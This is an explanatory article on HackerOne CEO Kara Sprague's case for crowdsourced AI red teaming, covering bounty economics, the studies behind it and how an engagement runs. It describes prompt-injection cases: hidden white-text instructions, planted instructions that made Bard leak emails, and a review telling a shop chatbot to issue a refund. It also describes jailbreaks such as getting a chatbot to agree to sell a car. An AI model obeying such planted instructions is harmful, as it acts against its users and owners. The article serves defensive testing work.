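# Kara Sprague on crowdsourced red teaming of AI models through HackerOne

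## Who Kara Sprague is and what HackerOne tests

Kara Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, a San Francisco company through which businesses and governments pay independent security researchers to find flaws in their systems. She recommends that companies building or deploying AI have such researchers attack it before it reaches users, and that they keep testing as the system changes. She addressed this advice to chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's computer security, in her 2025 post *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*. She argues that in-house teams and automated tools miss kinds of misuse that a large and varied crowd will think of.

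Sprague worked at the consultancy McKinsey and then at F5, which sells products for running and protecting applications. As F5's chief product officer, she ran a business with $1.3 billion in annual revenue. She succeeded Marten Mickos at HackerOne on November 4, 2024.

Sprague recommends AI red teaming, which HackerOne sells, so a CISO who follows her advice is a potential customer. Most of the numbers she cites in favor of red teaming come from HackerOne's own platform or surveys.

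### How a bug bounty works and how HackerOne earns from it

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone eligible who reports a valid flaw. HackerOne's *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?* describes the usual process. The customer first sets a range of rewards and defines the scope, meaning which websites, apps or models researchers may attack and what they must leave alone. A researcher who finds a flaw writes a report explaining it, the damage it could do and the steps to reproduce it. Somebody then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real, new and serious. If it is, the customer pays the researcher, usually more for a more serious flaw, and its engineers fix the problem and test the fix. Some bounties are open to everyone and others only to invited researchers, and a few run for a short period around a product launch. Adobe's program, which is about ten years old, has had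 more than 7,400 reports and over 1,400 researchers, according to HackerOne.

Under the HackerOne (2026) customer terms that took effect in May, the customer pays HackerOne a service fee and also provides the reward money in advance, which HackerOne passes on to the researchers. The customer sets the size of the rewards. The researchers are independent third parties, not employees or contractors of HackerOne. HackerOne does not vouch for the accuracy of their reports, so customers rely on them at their own risk. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes much the same arrangement for bounties on its own reporting platform, where each federal agency sets and funds its rewards and the platform handles the payment.

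In 2015, HackerOne collected 20% of the bounties its customers paid and gave its basic software away, Fortune (2015) reported. The 2026 terms leave the fee to each customer's order form. AWS Marketplace's *HackerOne* page lists a 12-month subscription at $500,000, plus a further charge if rewards exceed the pool the customer has committed. Buyers can ask for a private offer, so the list price may be a poor guide to what they pay.

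Sprague said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that HackerOne works with close to 20% of the Fortune 500. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) reported that researchers earned more than $47 million in rewards in the first half of 2026, up over 25% from a year earlier.

### What AI red teaming means

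According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the red team played the enemy in American war games during the Cold War, and computer security later borrowed the name for people who try to break into a building or network as a real intruder would. AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails.

Much AI red teaming involves no hacking in the older sense. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models by typing messages to them. One task was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to a break-in. It also warns that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure, since companies define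 red teaming differently.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Recap*, a write-up of a HackerOne question session, Sherrets quotes the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear on a funny example in which somebody told a chatbot that it was going to say yes to any offer, then got it to agree to sell a car.

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. If a restaurant tells its chatbot to keep ten recipes secret, a guest who gets the soup recipe by posing as the new cook has found a jailbreak. If the same pose gets all ten recipes, the jailbreak is universal.

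In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads while doing its job, and those instructions make the system act against its user or owner. For example, a toaster manufacturer could use white text on a white web page to tell any AI to call its toaster the best ever made. A shopper who asked an assistant for a neutral summary of the page would then get an advertisement.

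Specialists do not all use these terms this way. In the same question session, Joseph Thacker, who hunts for bugs in AI products, said the victim of a jailbreak is the model's developer, while the victim of a prompt injection is the company that built a product on the model. By that definition, the car trick, which Paxton-Fear offered as a jailbreak, looks more like a prompt injection, because the victim was the business selling the car. Comparing two firms' counts of prompt injections therefore requires knowing how each firm defines the term.

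### Safety and security

HackerOne looks for two kinds of AI flaws. Safety flaws let a model produce harmful, biased or forbidden output, while security flaws let an attacker use an AI system to reach data, accounts or functions that should be off limits to them. In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, Sprague describes safety work as guarding against what AI systems might do, and security work as guarding against what other people might do to those systems.

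A travel company might have a chatbot that answers questions, reads customers' emails and can change their bookings. If a user persuades it through role-play to write abuse about passengers from a particular country, the chatbot has a safety flaw. The harm is in the text, and nobody has broken into anything. The chatbot has a security flaw if a stranger emails the company a hidden instruction to forward another passenger's itinerary and the chatbot follows it, even if everything it writes is polite.

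Something close to the second case happened at Google. According to HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Thacker and two other researchers, Justin Gardner and Roni Carta, started testing Google's assistant Bard (now Gemini) when Google connected it to users' email and documents. In less than 24 hours, they showed that instructions planted in material Bard read could make it leak a victim's emails. Google paid them $20,000.

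The distinction between safety and security is less clear when a model leaks information. Sprague counts revealing sensitive information as a safety failure. HackerOne's *AI Systems Testing*, part of the company's documentation, classifies leaks by cause. A leak is a safety problem if the model discloses something sensitive while hallucinating (confidently making things up), and a security problem if an attacker gets around access controls to reach the data.

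The distinction matters when a company hires testers. Thacker warned that ordinary bug bounty hunters do not think about safety by default, so the customer has to specify which harmful outputs to look for. CSET, which has no testing service to sell, draws a similar line and thinks red teaming by prompts alone leans too far toward safety and misses attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. Sprague wants one executive to be in charge of both AI safety and AI security. She says most CISOs already are, citing a spring 2025 Oxford Economics survey of 400 CISOs in which more than 80% were responsible for both.

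### AI testing at HackerOne before Sprague

HackerOne was involved in testing AI systems three years before Sprague joined. At the time, Twitter cropped photographs around the point that a model predicted would attract attention. Twitter's own assessment had confirmed that the model did not treat all people fairly. Twitter (2021) then shared the code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for further harms between July 30 and August 6, in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition.

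This contest awarded prizes to the entries that judges scored highest against a rubric, whereas an ordinary bug bounty pays for each valid report. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the algorithm favored slim, young faces with light or warm skin. The runners-up found a bias against people with white or gray hair and a preference for English over Arabic script.

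HackerOne took in the entries and paid out the prizes, while Twitter provided the rubric and the judging panel. Rice, Sherrets and Prins later wrote in *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne* that the findings had informed improvements to the algorithms. Twitter's follow-up post, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, gives a slightly different account. In May, before the challenge, Twitter had begun changing how photographs appeared because it had concluded that people make cropping decisions better than a model does. It drew a more general lesson from the challenge itself, that it could not solve such problems alone.

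The playbook dates from soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and adapts the bug bounty to safety testing. Rice and colleagues, all three at HackerOne, found that teams of 15 to 25 testers worked best, on engagements of 15 to 60 days, though a handful of customers kept one going with no end date. (The current service runs for 15 or 30 days, according to HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*.) To test usefully, testers needed to know what the system was for and what safeguards it had. Most engagements were private because of the material involved. Testers received a fixed fee for taking part, plus rewards for producing particular unsafe results. Because the work can involve offensive content, the playbook calls for adult testers who have explicitly agreed to it, with mental health support and breaks.

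More than 90 researchers had taken part by then. In one two-week engagement, a team of 18 made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and over 100 in total. HackerOne doesn't name the customer or say how serious the findings were. The figures are decent evidence that a team like this finds flaws quickly. They don't show whether the customer's own staff would have found the same flaws, which is the part of Sprague's case that most needs evidence.

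When HackerOne announced Sprague's appointment in September 2024, it reported 200% growth over twelve months in its "pentesting and AI red teaming business." Pentesting, or penetration testing, is an older service in which a small team methodically examines a system for a fixed period, usually against a checklist. HackerOne gave no separate figure for AI, so it is unclear how large the AI business was when Sprague took over, but the company was already offering and promoting AI red teaming.

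### Where Sprague makes her case

Sprague has written and spoken about this fairly often. Four statements carry most of the argument:

- *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*, the 2025 post to CISOs, is her most direct plea for having outsiders test AI systems. Her examples are the AI company Anthropic and Snap, which makes Snapchat.
- In the McKinsey interview, from May 2026, she argued that the spread of AI systems gives attackers more to aim at, and that companies now struggle more with fixing flaws than with finding them.
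- In the July 2026 article for Infosecurity Magazine, Sprague warned that companies relying on the same few AI models to check their software will share the same blind spots.
- Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, interviewed her for Help Net Security in November. She said there that the number of HackerOne programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%.

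She also wrote an article on AI autonomy for CPO Magazine in November 2025 and *AI floods security teams with findings* for TechRadar in September 2026.

In 2025 Sprague wrote mostly about attacks on AI. In 2026 she talks more about using AI to find bugs in software of every kind, and about whether human hackers will still have work. She argues for a varied crowd in both years, but much of her later evidence, including the $47 million, concerns bug bounties in general and is only indirectly relevant to AI red teaming.

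She also sounds less certain than she did. In CRN's *HackerOne CEO*, a 2025 interview, she said that ethical hackers would keep a central role and that she did not see this changing even over ten years. In November 2026, Zorz asked her how long people would stay ahead of AI in judging what a flaw means for a business, and she declined to give a date.

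## Why Sprague says a crowd finds what internal teams miss

Sprague gives four reasons for having outsiders test AI systems, two in her 2025 post to CISOs and two more in her July 2026 article for Infosecurity Magazine. Some are reasons to use outsiders rather than employees, and others are reasons to use people rather than machines.

### Her four reasons

One reason is that outsiders bring varied skills and ideas. Sprague told CISOs in 2025 that HackerOne's researchers offer a range of attack techniques. In 2026, she told Zorz that people would attack a system in different ways, so some find what others missed. Suppose an airline launches a chatbot. A former fraud investigator might try to get refunds out of it, while a keen role-player might try to get it to play a different character. The engineers who wrote its safeguards are more likely to test the attacks they designed those safeguards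 to stop.

Sprague also argued in the same post that security talent is so scarce that companies can no longer rely only on in-house expertise. She gave no figures for the shortage. Because this argument is about capacity, it is much stronger for a company with two security engineers and a new chatbot than for an AI developer that already has a large red team.

In 2026, Sprague added that the reviewer of a piece of work should not be its author. Her example is an AI model that reviews and approves code it wrote. She says a model tends to approve its own work, so the bugs it misses remain in the code. She asks for "a different model, a different method or a different mind." Only the last of these requires a person, who could be an employee who had no part in building the product. HackerOne's researchers are not fully independent either, since the customer sets their scope and rewards.

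Sprague also argues that testers who rely on the same few AI models have the same blind spots. If every company checks its software with the same models, a flaw that one company misses is likely to get past the others too. She says capable attackers look for this kind of flaw. She thinks thousands of independent researchers avoid the problem because they start from ideas that no model shares.

### From human creativity to business judgment

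In 2025, Sprague wrote that AI "cannot replace the creativity, intuition, or contextual understanding" of skilled security professionals. HackerOne had some supporting data from fully autonomous AI agents, which had submitted over 560 valid reports on its platform by October 2025, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*. SecurityBrief reported that the agents had a 49% success rate and that, in HackerOne's view, they could find surface flaws, but deeper ones still required human creativity.

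By July 2026, Sprague called the most advanced models formidable and accepted that they could find flaws and combine them into working attacks on their own. She now made a narrower objection. She wrote that a model's ideas still follow its training, so a hundred runs give variations on one kind of idea.

In November, she told Zorz that people are still better than AI at judging what a flaw means for the organization. She said AI is less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. For example, an airline might refund any ticket within 24 hours of booking and also let passengers change their travel dates for free. If changing the date restarts the 24 hours, a passenger can get a refund on any ticket at any time. Every part of the software works as its engineers intended, so a tester has to understand what the airline wanted to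 see the problem.

HackerOne (2026) surveyed 408 of its active researchers. Of these, 72% named business logic flaws like this one as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs. These answers show how the researchers see their own work, but not whether an AI model would have found the same flaws.

Sprague would not say when humans will lose their advantage, but she expects that understanding an organization and recommending what to fix will remain a substantial part of the work.

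This newer argument is a decent reason to keep people involved, but a weaker reason to hire outsiders. The airline's own staff know far more than a stranger about its refund rules and which losses would hurt it most. Sprague herself says that deciding what to fix first depends on knowing which losses would hurt most. An outsider may still be quicker to notice an abuse that employees have stopped seeing, but that is her original argument about variety.

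### How much a shared blind spot matters

Some made-up numbers, which don't come from Sprague or HackerOne, help show why shared blind spots would be a serious problem.

Suppose 30 people test a chatbot, and each has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 30 miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Now suppose that 30% of the flaws lie in a blind spot that all 30 testers share. The group misses all of those and about 4% of the rest, for a total of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.042, or about 33%.

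| Testers | Flaws missed, no shared blind spot | Flaws missed, 30% in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 71% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 33.0% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 30.1% |
| 30, plus one without the blind spot | 3.8% | 29.7% |

When a group shares a blind spot, doubling the group from 30 people to 60 barely helps. Adding one person who is no more skilled than the others but doesn't have the blind spot helps slightly more than adding 30 who do.

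The table also has a less convenient implication for HackerOne. Going from five testers to 30 cuts the missed flaws from 59% to about 4% without any help from variety, beyond the assumption that the testers don't all fail together. A company could get some of that benefit by running an automated tool many more times. The special value of a human crowd therefore depends on whether people can see what the models can't. (Real flaws also differ in difficulty. Almost everyone finds some and almost nobody finds others, so large groups do less well in practice than this simple calculation suggests.)

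There is fairly good evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two large collections of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the study's baselines. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models from different companies make predictions on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

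Neither study involved looking for security flaws, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used GPT-4o, now an old model. The studies support Sprague's premise about models but don't show how large the blind spot is in AI red teaming.

### A crowd that uses the same models

Sprague told McKinsey in spring 2026 that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, the most advanced ones. This complicates her case for using a crowd. If the researchers get their ideas from the same few models that companies use, they may pick up the same blind spots, and 30 people could behave more like a few models run many times.

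Bug bounty researchers outside HackerOne also use AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes the company's bug bounty for flaws in WordPress, the website software. The share of reports from researchers who said they had used AI in some form rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by spring 2026.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers use AI for. Someone who thinks of the refund trick and then asks a model to write the test script has brought a new idea, unlike someone who asks the model what to try. Sprague describes researchers as building their own tools around AI to look for deeper flaws, which would preserve a good deal of variety.

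Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer of HackerOne, takes a similar view. She now runs Luta Security, which advises on handling software flaws. In TechFinitive's *Don’t panic, says Katie Moussouris*, she said results depend less on the model than on the "harness," the instructions and tools an expert puts around it. So two researchers using the same model with different harnesses could find quite different things.

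HackerOne could test this with its own records. Triage already involves checking whether a report is new, so the company could see whether researchers who use AI heavily duplicate one another's findings more often than those who don't. If they do, the crowd is losing variety. The headline findings of its 2026 research report don't include this comparison. Sprague's premise about models looks sound, but without that figure her premise about people is mostly untested, and it's hard to say how far the 90% undermines her argument.

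### Uneven skill

A crowd's variety is useful only if its members can also carry out attacks. In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day AI red teaming contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzed the results. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. Of the active participants, 98.2% solved the first task, but only 34.1% solved the last, which required several steps.

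The 98.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a player counted as active only after solving at least one task. The drop by the final task is more informative. Of the 124 players who solved ten or more tasks, 73 solved the final one, compared with one of the 93 who solved fewer than ten.

A company that invited 20 of the active players at random could expect about seven of them to be able to finish the hardest task. A crowd's size is therefore a poor guide to how many of its members can find a difficult flaw, and much depends on how HackerOne chooses testers for each customer.

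The contest also supports the argument for variety a little. Bozdemir and colleagues report that some teams solved the final task without using a feature the intended solution relied on. Sprague expects this kind of surprise from outsiders. But everyone in the contest attacked the same practice systems, and no internal team took part for comparison.

### What HackerOne's growth shows

HackerOne's figures show that companies are buying more of this testing. Valid AI reports rose 222%, but the number of programs with AI in scope doubled, so reports per program rose only about 60%. The biggest increase, 557%, was in reports of leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, though the starting number may have been small.

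The 60% could have several causes. Customers may have put more of their AI products in scope, the products may have had more flaws, or researchers may have had better tools. None of these would mean that outsiders find flaws that employees miss.

The $47 million in payouts for the first half of 2026, up over 25%, covers all kinds of bug bounties. HackerOne puts the total for July 2025 to June 2026 at $89.1 million, only 10% above the $81 million in its previous annual report, so much of the growth seems to be recent.

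Sprague argues that payouts would be falling if AI were displacing researchers. A skeptic would naturally reply that this doesn't follow, because HackerOne pays for valid findings whether or not AI produced them. Payouts could keep rising while models did more and more of the finding. To show that a crowd beats an internal team, HackerOne would need to compare what each finds in the same system in the same amount of time, since sales growth doesn't measure that.

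### People against automated testing

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks more directly, using data from Crucible, a free site where people practice attacking language models. The data covers 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. However, successful manual attempts were several times faster than successful automated ones.

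The study compared people who used scripts with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how an AI model would do alone. The users also chose their own methods, and those able to write attack scripts may have been more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. That makes the speed comparison particularly unreliable.

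They recommend that people come up with promising ideas and automated tools try variations, much like the mix of automation and human insight that Sprague recommended in 2025. But users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Perhaps users switched methods when they got stuck, which would put more of the hard cases in the mixed group.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people often miss strange-looking but effective inputs that automated methods find, though they have discovered some strategies that automated methods fail to come up with. It also cites evidence that the best AI attackers already matched experienced human red teamers. More recently, OpenAI reported that intensive automated red teaming had found universal jailbreaks, which are among the most valuable findings a human tester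 can make.

Comparisons like these can be unfair to either side. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human testers tend to draw on their expertise in a specific field, while instructions for AI agents target harm in general. If a doctor finds more dangerous medical advice than an AI agent does, that may be partly because someone asked the doctor to look for it.

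The most serious challenge to Sprague's view of AI came in December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on its hardest simulated company network, which, unlike earlier ones, contained no weak path for models to find. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI counts as original security research.

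The conditions helped the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than planned. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Sprague's 2025 claim about creativity, and it casts some doubt on her July 2026 claim that models only produce variations of one kind. It also weakens the argument that companies need a crowd because specialists are scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a company short of experts may soon have a cheaper option than a crowd, if it can get a model that will do the work.

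Her point about business judgment holds up better. A computer can check whether an attacker has broken into a network, but not whether a refund rule is too generous. The test also used an ordinary corporate network, so it is weak evidence of how well these models would red team a chatbot. The models still have limits, too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top "Elite" category. Sprague's refusal to name a date looks sensible, since AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the institute's network to hold for a lot longer.

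In March 2026, Moussouris warned the BSides security conference in San Francisco that automation would threaten security professionals' careers unless they acted. The Stack quoted her as calling security the "canary in the coal mine" for AI taking over human jobs. By the summer, she was more hopeful. She told TechFinitive that companies that had laid people off were hiring again because humans were proving cheaper and more accurate. She gave no figures, and the interview came before the AISI test.

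Her warning matters for Sprague's argument even if the best researchers keep their jobs. Sprague says easy findings now pay less, and many beginners earn money from them while they learn. If fewer beginners can afford to stay, HackerOne could end up with a smaller group of experts who use similar tools and think in similar ways.

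## How a HackerOne AI red teaming engagement works

Suppose an online shoe shop has built a support chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The shop pays an AI developer to use the underlying model. Before launching the chatbot, the shop hires HackerOne to attack it.

HackerOne divides an AI red teaming engagement into six steps: scoping, threat modeling, choosing researchers, testing, reporting, and fixing and retesting. Scoping and reporting take about a week each, and testing takes 15 or 30 days.

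### Scoping

The shop begins by telling HackerOne which systems it wants tested and what worries it most. By the end of the week, it has a written scope and a set of objectives. The scope would include the chat window, the order lookup and the refund tool, but not the payment company's servers, because the shop doesn't own them.

The shop also provides documentation. HackerOne recommends diagrams of the system, the model's name and version, its known safeguards, and example prompts with the answers they should produce. This saves testers time and helps them recognize misbehavior. If the shop hasn't documented whether the chatbot may refund worn shoes, a tester who gets such a refund can't tell whether it is a flaw.

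Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, says in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* that public red teaming isn't possible because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. CSET (2024) reports that DEF CON's 2024 exercise defined a flaw as behavior that significantly violated the model card, which describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. Testers therefore have no standard for judging behavior the card doesn't cover.

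HackerOne's answer is the documentation it asks for and the threat modeling that follows. That is a decent answer for the shoe shop, because its chatbot has a narrow job that the shop can describe in a few pages. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that people use for everything from poetry to tax advice.

### Threat modeling

Next, a HackerOne specialist called a Solutions Architect runs a workshop with the shop's staff. HackerOne asks customers to name their "nightmare scenarios." The shop might fear that a stranger will collect refunds on other people's orders, or that the chatbot will insult a customer's religion and a screenshot will spread online. The workshop turns these fears into a test plan that defines what counts as success. For harmful text, the plan can list flags, which are specific forbidden outputs, each with a fixed payment.

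Cattell also argues, in Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, that red teaming doesn't account for "unknown unknowns." A plan built on the worst outcomes the shop can imagine will steer testers toward those outcomes. HackerOne encourages testers to explore further and suggests bonuses for new kinds of attack, which should help somewhat. But a 30-day test can't cover a model update that arrives on day 40. HackerOne partly concedes this by saying red teaming works best as part of continuous testing.

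DEF CON's organizers want something closer to the public catalog of known software flaws, in which many organizations track problems together. The shoe shop could then look up tricks that other shops had already found to work on the same model. Cattell aims to make any break "expensive and short lived."

### Which flaws are eligible

Many companies wouldn't pay someone for getting their chatbot to insult a customer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outside researchers. In its January 2026 version, 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies.

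The vendors that did mention AI were much more likely to accept reports of security flaws than safety flaws. Unauthorized data access was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaks in three of 11 and hallucinations in one of seven. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

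A private engagement lets the shop pay for findings that most public programs would reject. Piao and colleagues didn't study private programs or red teaming, so their figures don't show how often HackerOne's AI customers exclude jailbreaks. In ordinary bounty programs, they found 49 vendors that host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd but hadn't updated them for AI. A researcher can label a report as prompt injection on the platform's form but has no way to know whether the vendor will accept it.

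### Choosing the researchers

HackerOne uses the test plan to pick a team from more than a thousand researchers who focus on AI, based on their skills, their knowledge of the customer's field and any demographic or geographic requirements. The shoe shop might want someone who knows refund fraud and, if it sells in France, a few French speakers. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming* mentions a public leaderboard that shows researchers' reputation, impact and accuracy.

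Choosing testers by their record makes sense because skill varies so much, but it makes it hard for newcomers to get in. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about AI developers, covering programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not HackerOne's red teaming service. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks and Anthropic's for jailbreaks both require relevant experience and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The essay proposes a practice environment where people without credentials could show what they can do. HackerOne's contest with Hack The Box was similar and would be a sensible way to find testers.

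### Testing

The shop should give the testers a copy of the chatbot that behaves like the real one, with test accounts and invented orders. HackerOne also recommends recording the testers' interactions and changing the model as little as possible. If the AI developer updates the model on day 12, a tester may not be able to repeat an attack that worked on day 11.

The human testers now work alongside an AI agent that attempts prompt injections. HackerOne (2026) launched this agent on March 18, and its product page says every AI red teaming engagement includes it. Singh and Bozdemir explain in *From Guardrails to Proof* that the agent writes a test plan and then attacks over several turns of conversation. It also plants instructions in material the system reads.

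At the shoe shop, the agent might post a product review containing a hidden instruction to refund the reader's last order to a particular gift card. It would then pose as a customer and ask the chatbot what people think of the shoes. A filter that checks only the customer's message would let this harmless question through. If the chatbot reads the review and issues the refund, the agent saves a severity rating and a record that the shop's engineers can replay.

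It is a little unclear how much of the checking people do. The product page says human researchers confirm the agent's results, but Singh and Bozdemir say the agent itself confirms the real-world impact, while researchers contribute judgment and creative combinations of attacks. In the gift card case, a person would be useful for checking whether the shop would have lost money or a later fraud check would have stopped the refund.

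### What the shop pays for

HackerOne recommends paying more for more severe security flaws. It also recommends higher rates for systems that have already been thoroughly tested or take a lot of work to set up.

| Severity | Recommended minimum | Already well tested, or hard to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $3,000–$5,000 | $7,000–$10,000 |
| High | $2,000–$2,500 | $2,500–$5,000 |
| Medium | $750–$1,500 | $750–$2,000 |
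| Low | $200–$500 | $100–$500 |

A flaw's severity depends on what the attacker gains and isn't always obvious. In HackerOne's sample criteria, a leak of an assistant's hidden system prompt is a high-severity flaw worth $5,000, or a low-severity flaw worth $500 if the prompt contains nothing sensitive. If the shop's prompt mentions the $200 refund limit, someone has to decide whether the limit is sensitive, and that decision could change the tester's payment by $4,500.

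HackerOne recommends flags for safety flaws because there may be many ways to get the same forbidden output. One tester might get the chatbot to insult a customer's religion by asking it to play a rude comedian, and another by making the request in Welsh. Under an ordinary bounty, the second report would count as a duplicate if it exposed the same underlying flaw. Under the flag system, each new method earns the fixed payment. HackerOne's example is $250 for a prompt that generates an image containing blood.

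Suppose the shop sets ten flags at $250 each, and the testers find five distinct methods for each one. The shop pays 10 × 5 × $250, or $12,500. If it paid only for the first method for each flag, it would pay 10 × $250, or $2,500, but it might block the rude comedian method and never learn about the Welsh one. The extra $10,000 pays for 40 more methods that the shop can defend against.

The drawback is that testers have a reason to present small variations as new methods. For example, asking the model to play a rude comedian and asking it to play a rude pirate are probably the same method. The shop should decide what counts as a new method before testing starts, and HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming* says Solutions Architects help define the flag criteria.

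The June 2026 essay is critical of what AI developers pay. It reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings since July 2025. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. The essay's author thinks the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have taken part, or OpenAI may have kept payouts down by judging reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects. The essay also wants higher maximum rewards for the most dangerous findings. (Google's maximum for AI flaws was $20,000.)

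HackerOne's suggested rates compare well with a $250 average, but customers are free to pay less.

### Triage

Triage is harder for a chatbot than for most software because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose a prompt makes the shop's chatbot insult a customer one time in ten. A triager who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The chance of seeing no insult is still 35% after ten tries, and about 4% after 30.

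DEF CON's 2024 exercise required participants to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI asks for a safety flaw to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, though it may accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high. The essay calls the 50% threshold far too demanding, since a terrorist seeking help with a weapon needs only one success.

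The essay is right about dangerous attacks that are easy to repeat. Someone using the one-in-ten prompt has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. But a threshold does protect triagers from spending days on flukes. A fairer rule might require less reliability for attacks that could do more harm. HackerOne's guide to these engagements gives no fixed success rate.

Triagers also have to decide whether an output is harmful. If a customer asks the chatbot for brutal honesty and it tells him his shoes are hideous, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a flaw. CSET notes that judges at the 2024 exercise worked all weekend assessing reports by hand. In a HackerOne engagement, the Solutions Architect helps evaluate subjective reports, and HackerOne's AI agent, Hai, classifies findings.

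The number of reports is also a problem in bug bounties generally. Sprague told McKinsey that reports to HackerOne had risen 76% in a year and that the share of valid ones had held steady. Invalid reports therefore rose 76% too. If a quarter of reports are valid, a company that used to get 100 reports, 75 of them invalid, now gets 176, with 132 invalid.

Some programs have done much worse. TechSpot reported that in the bug bounty for curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the share of reports confirmed as flaws fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025 as many poor AI-written reports came in.

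In July 2026, Sprague wrote that HackerOne had begun reviewing reports from proven researchers first, meaning those with a record of valid, reproducible findings that don't duplicate earlier ones. She admits that other people's reports now wait longer. She says HackerOne will have "built a faster gate" if talented newcomers can't earn that priority quickly.

This seems a reasonable way to ration triagers' time, but newcomers need verdicts on their reports to build a record, so slower verdicts may also keep them at the back of the queue for longer. Measures against noise can also delay good reports. TechSpot describes a seven-person team, Bynario, that used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in Apple's products in three weeks. Apple's new quota system initially blocked the team when it tried to report five of them.

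### Reporting, fixing and retesting

After testing ends, HackerOne takes about a week to turn the validated findings into a report. The shop receives the threat model, the failures and successful jailbreaks, and recommendations for fixing them. HackerOne also matches findings to published standards, such as OWASP's top ten list of risks in language model applications, so the shop can show an auditor what it tested.

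Some fixes are simple. If a stranger can get a refund on someone else's order through a shop's chatbot, engineers can make the refund tool check who placed the order. The check works whatever the stranger tells the chatbot, and a tester can quickly confirm that it works.

The religious insults are harder to fix because they come from patterns the model learned in training, not from a single line of code. Removing them may require retraining the model, which the shop can't do because it rents the model. The shop can change the chatbot's instructions, filter its answers or report the problem to the AI developer, but a new phrasing could still produce the insults. Piao and colleagues found that researchers may not know whether to report such a flaw to the company that made the product or the one that made the model.

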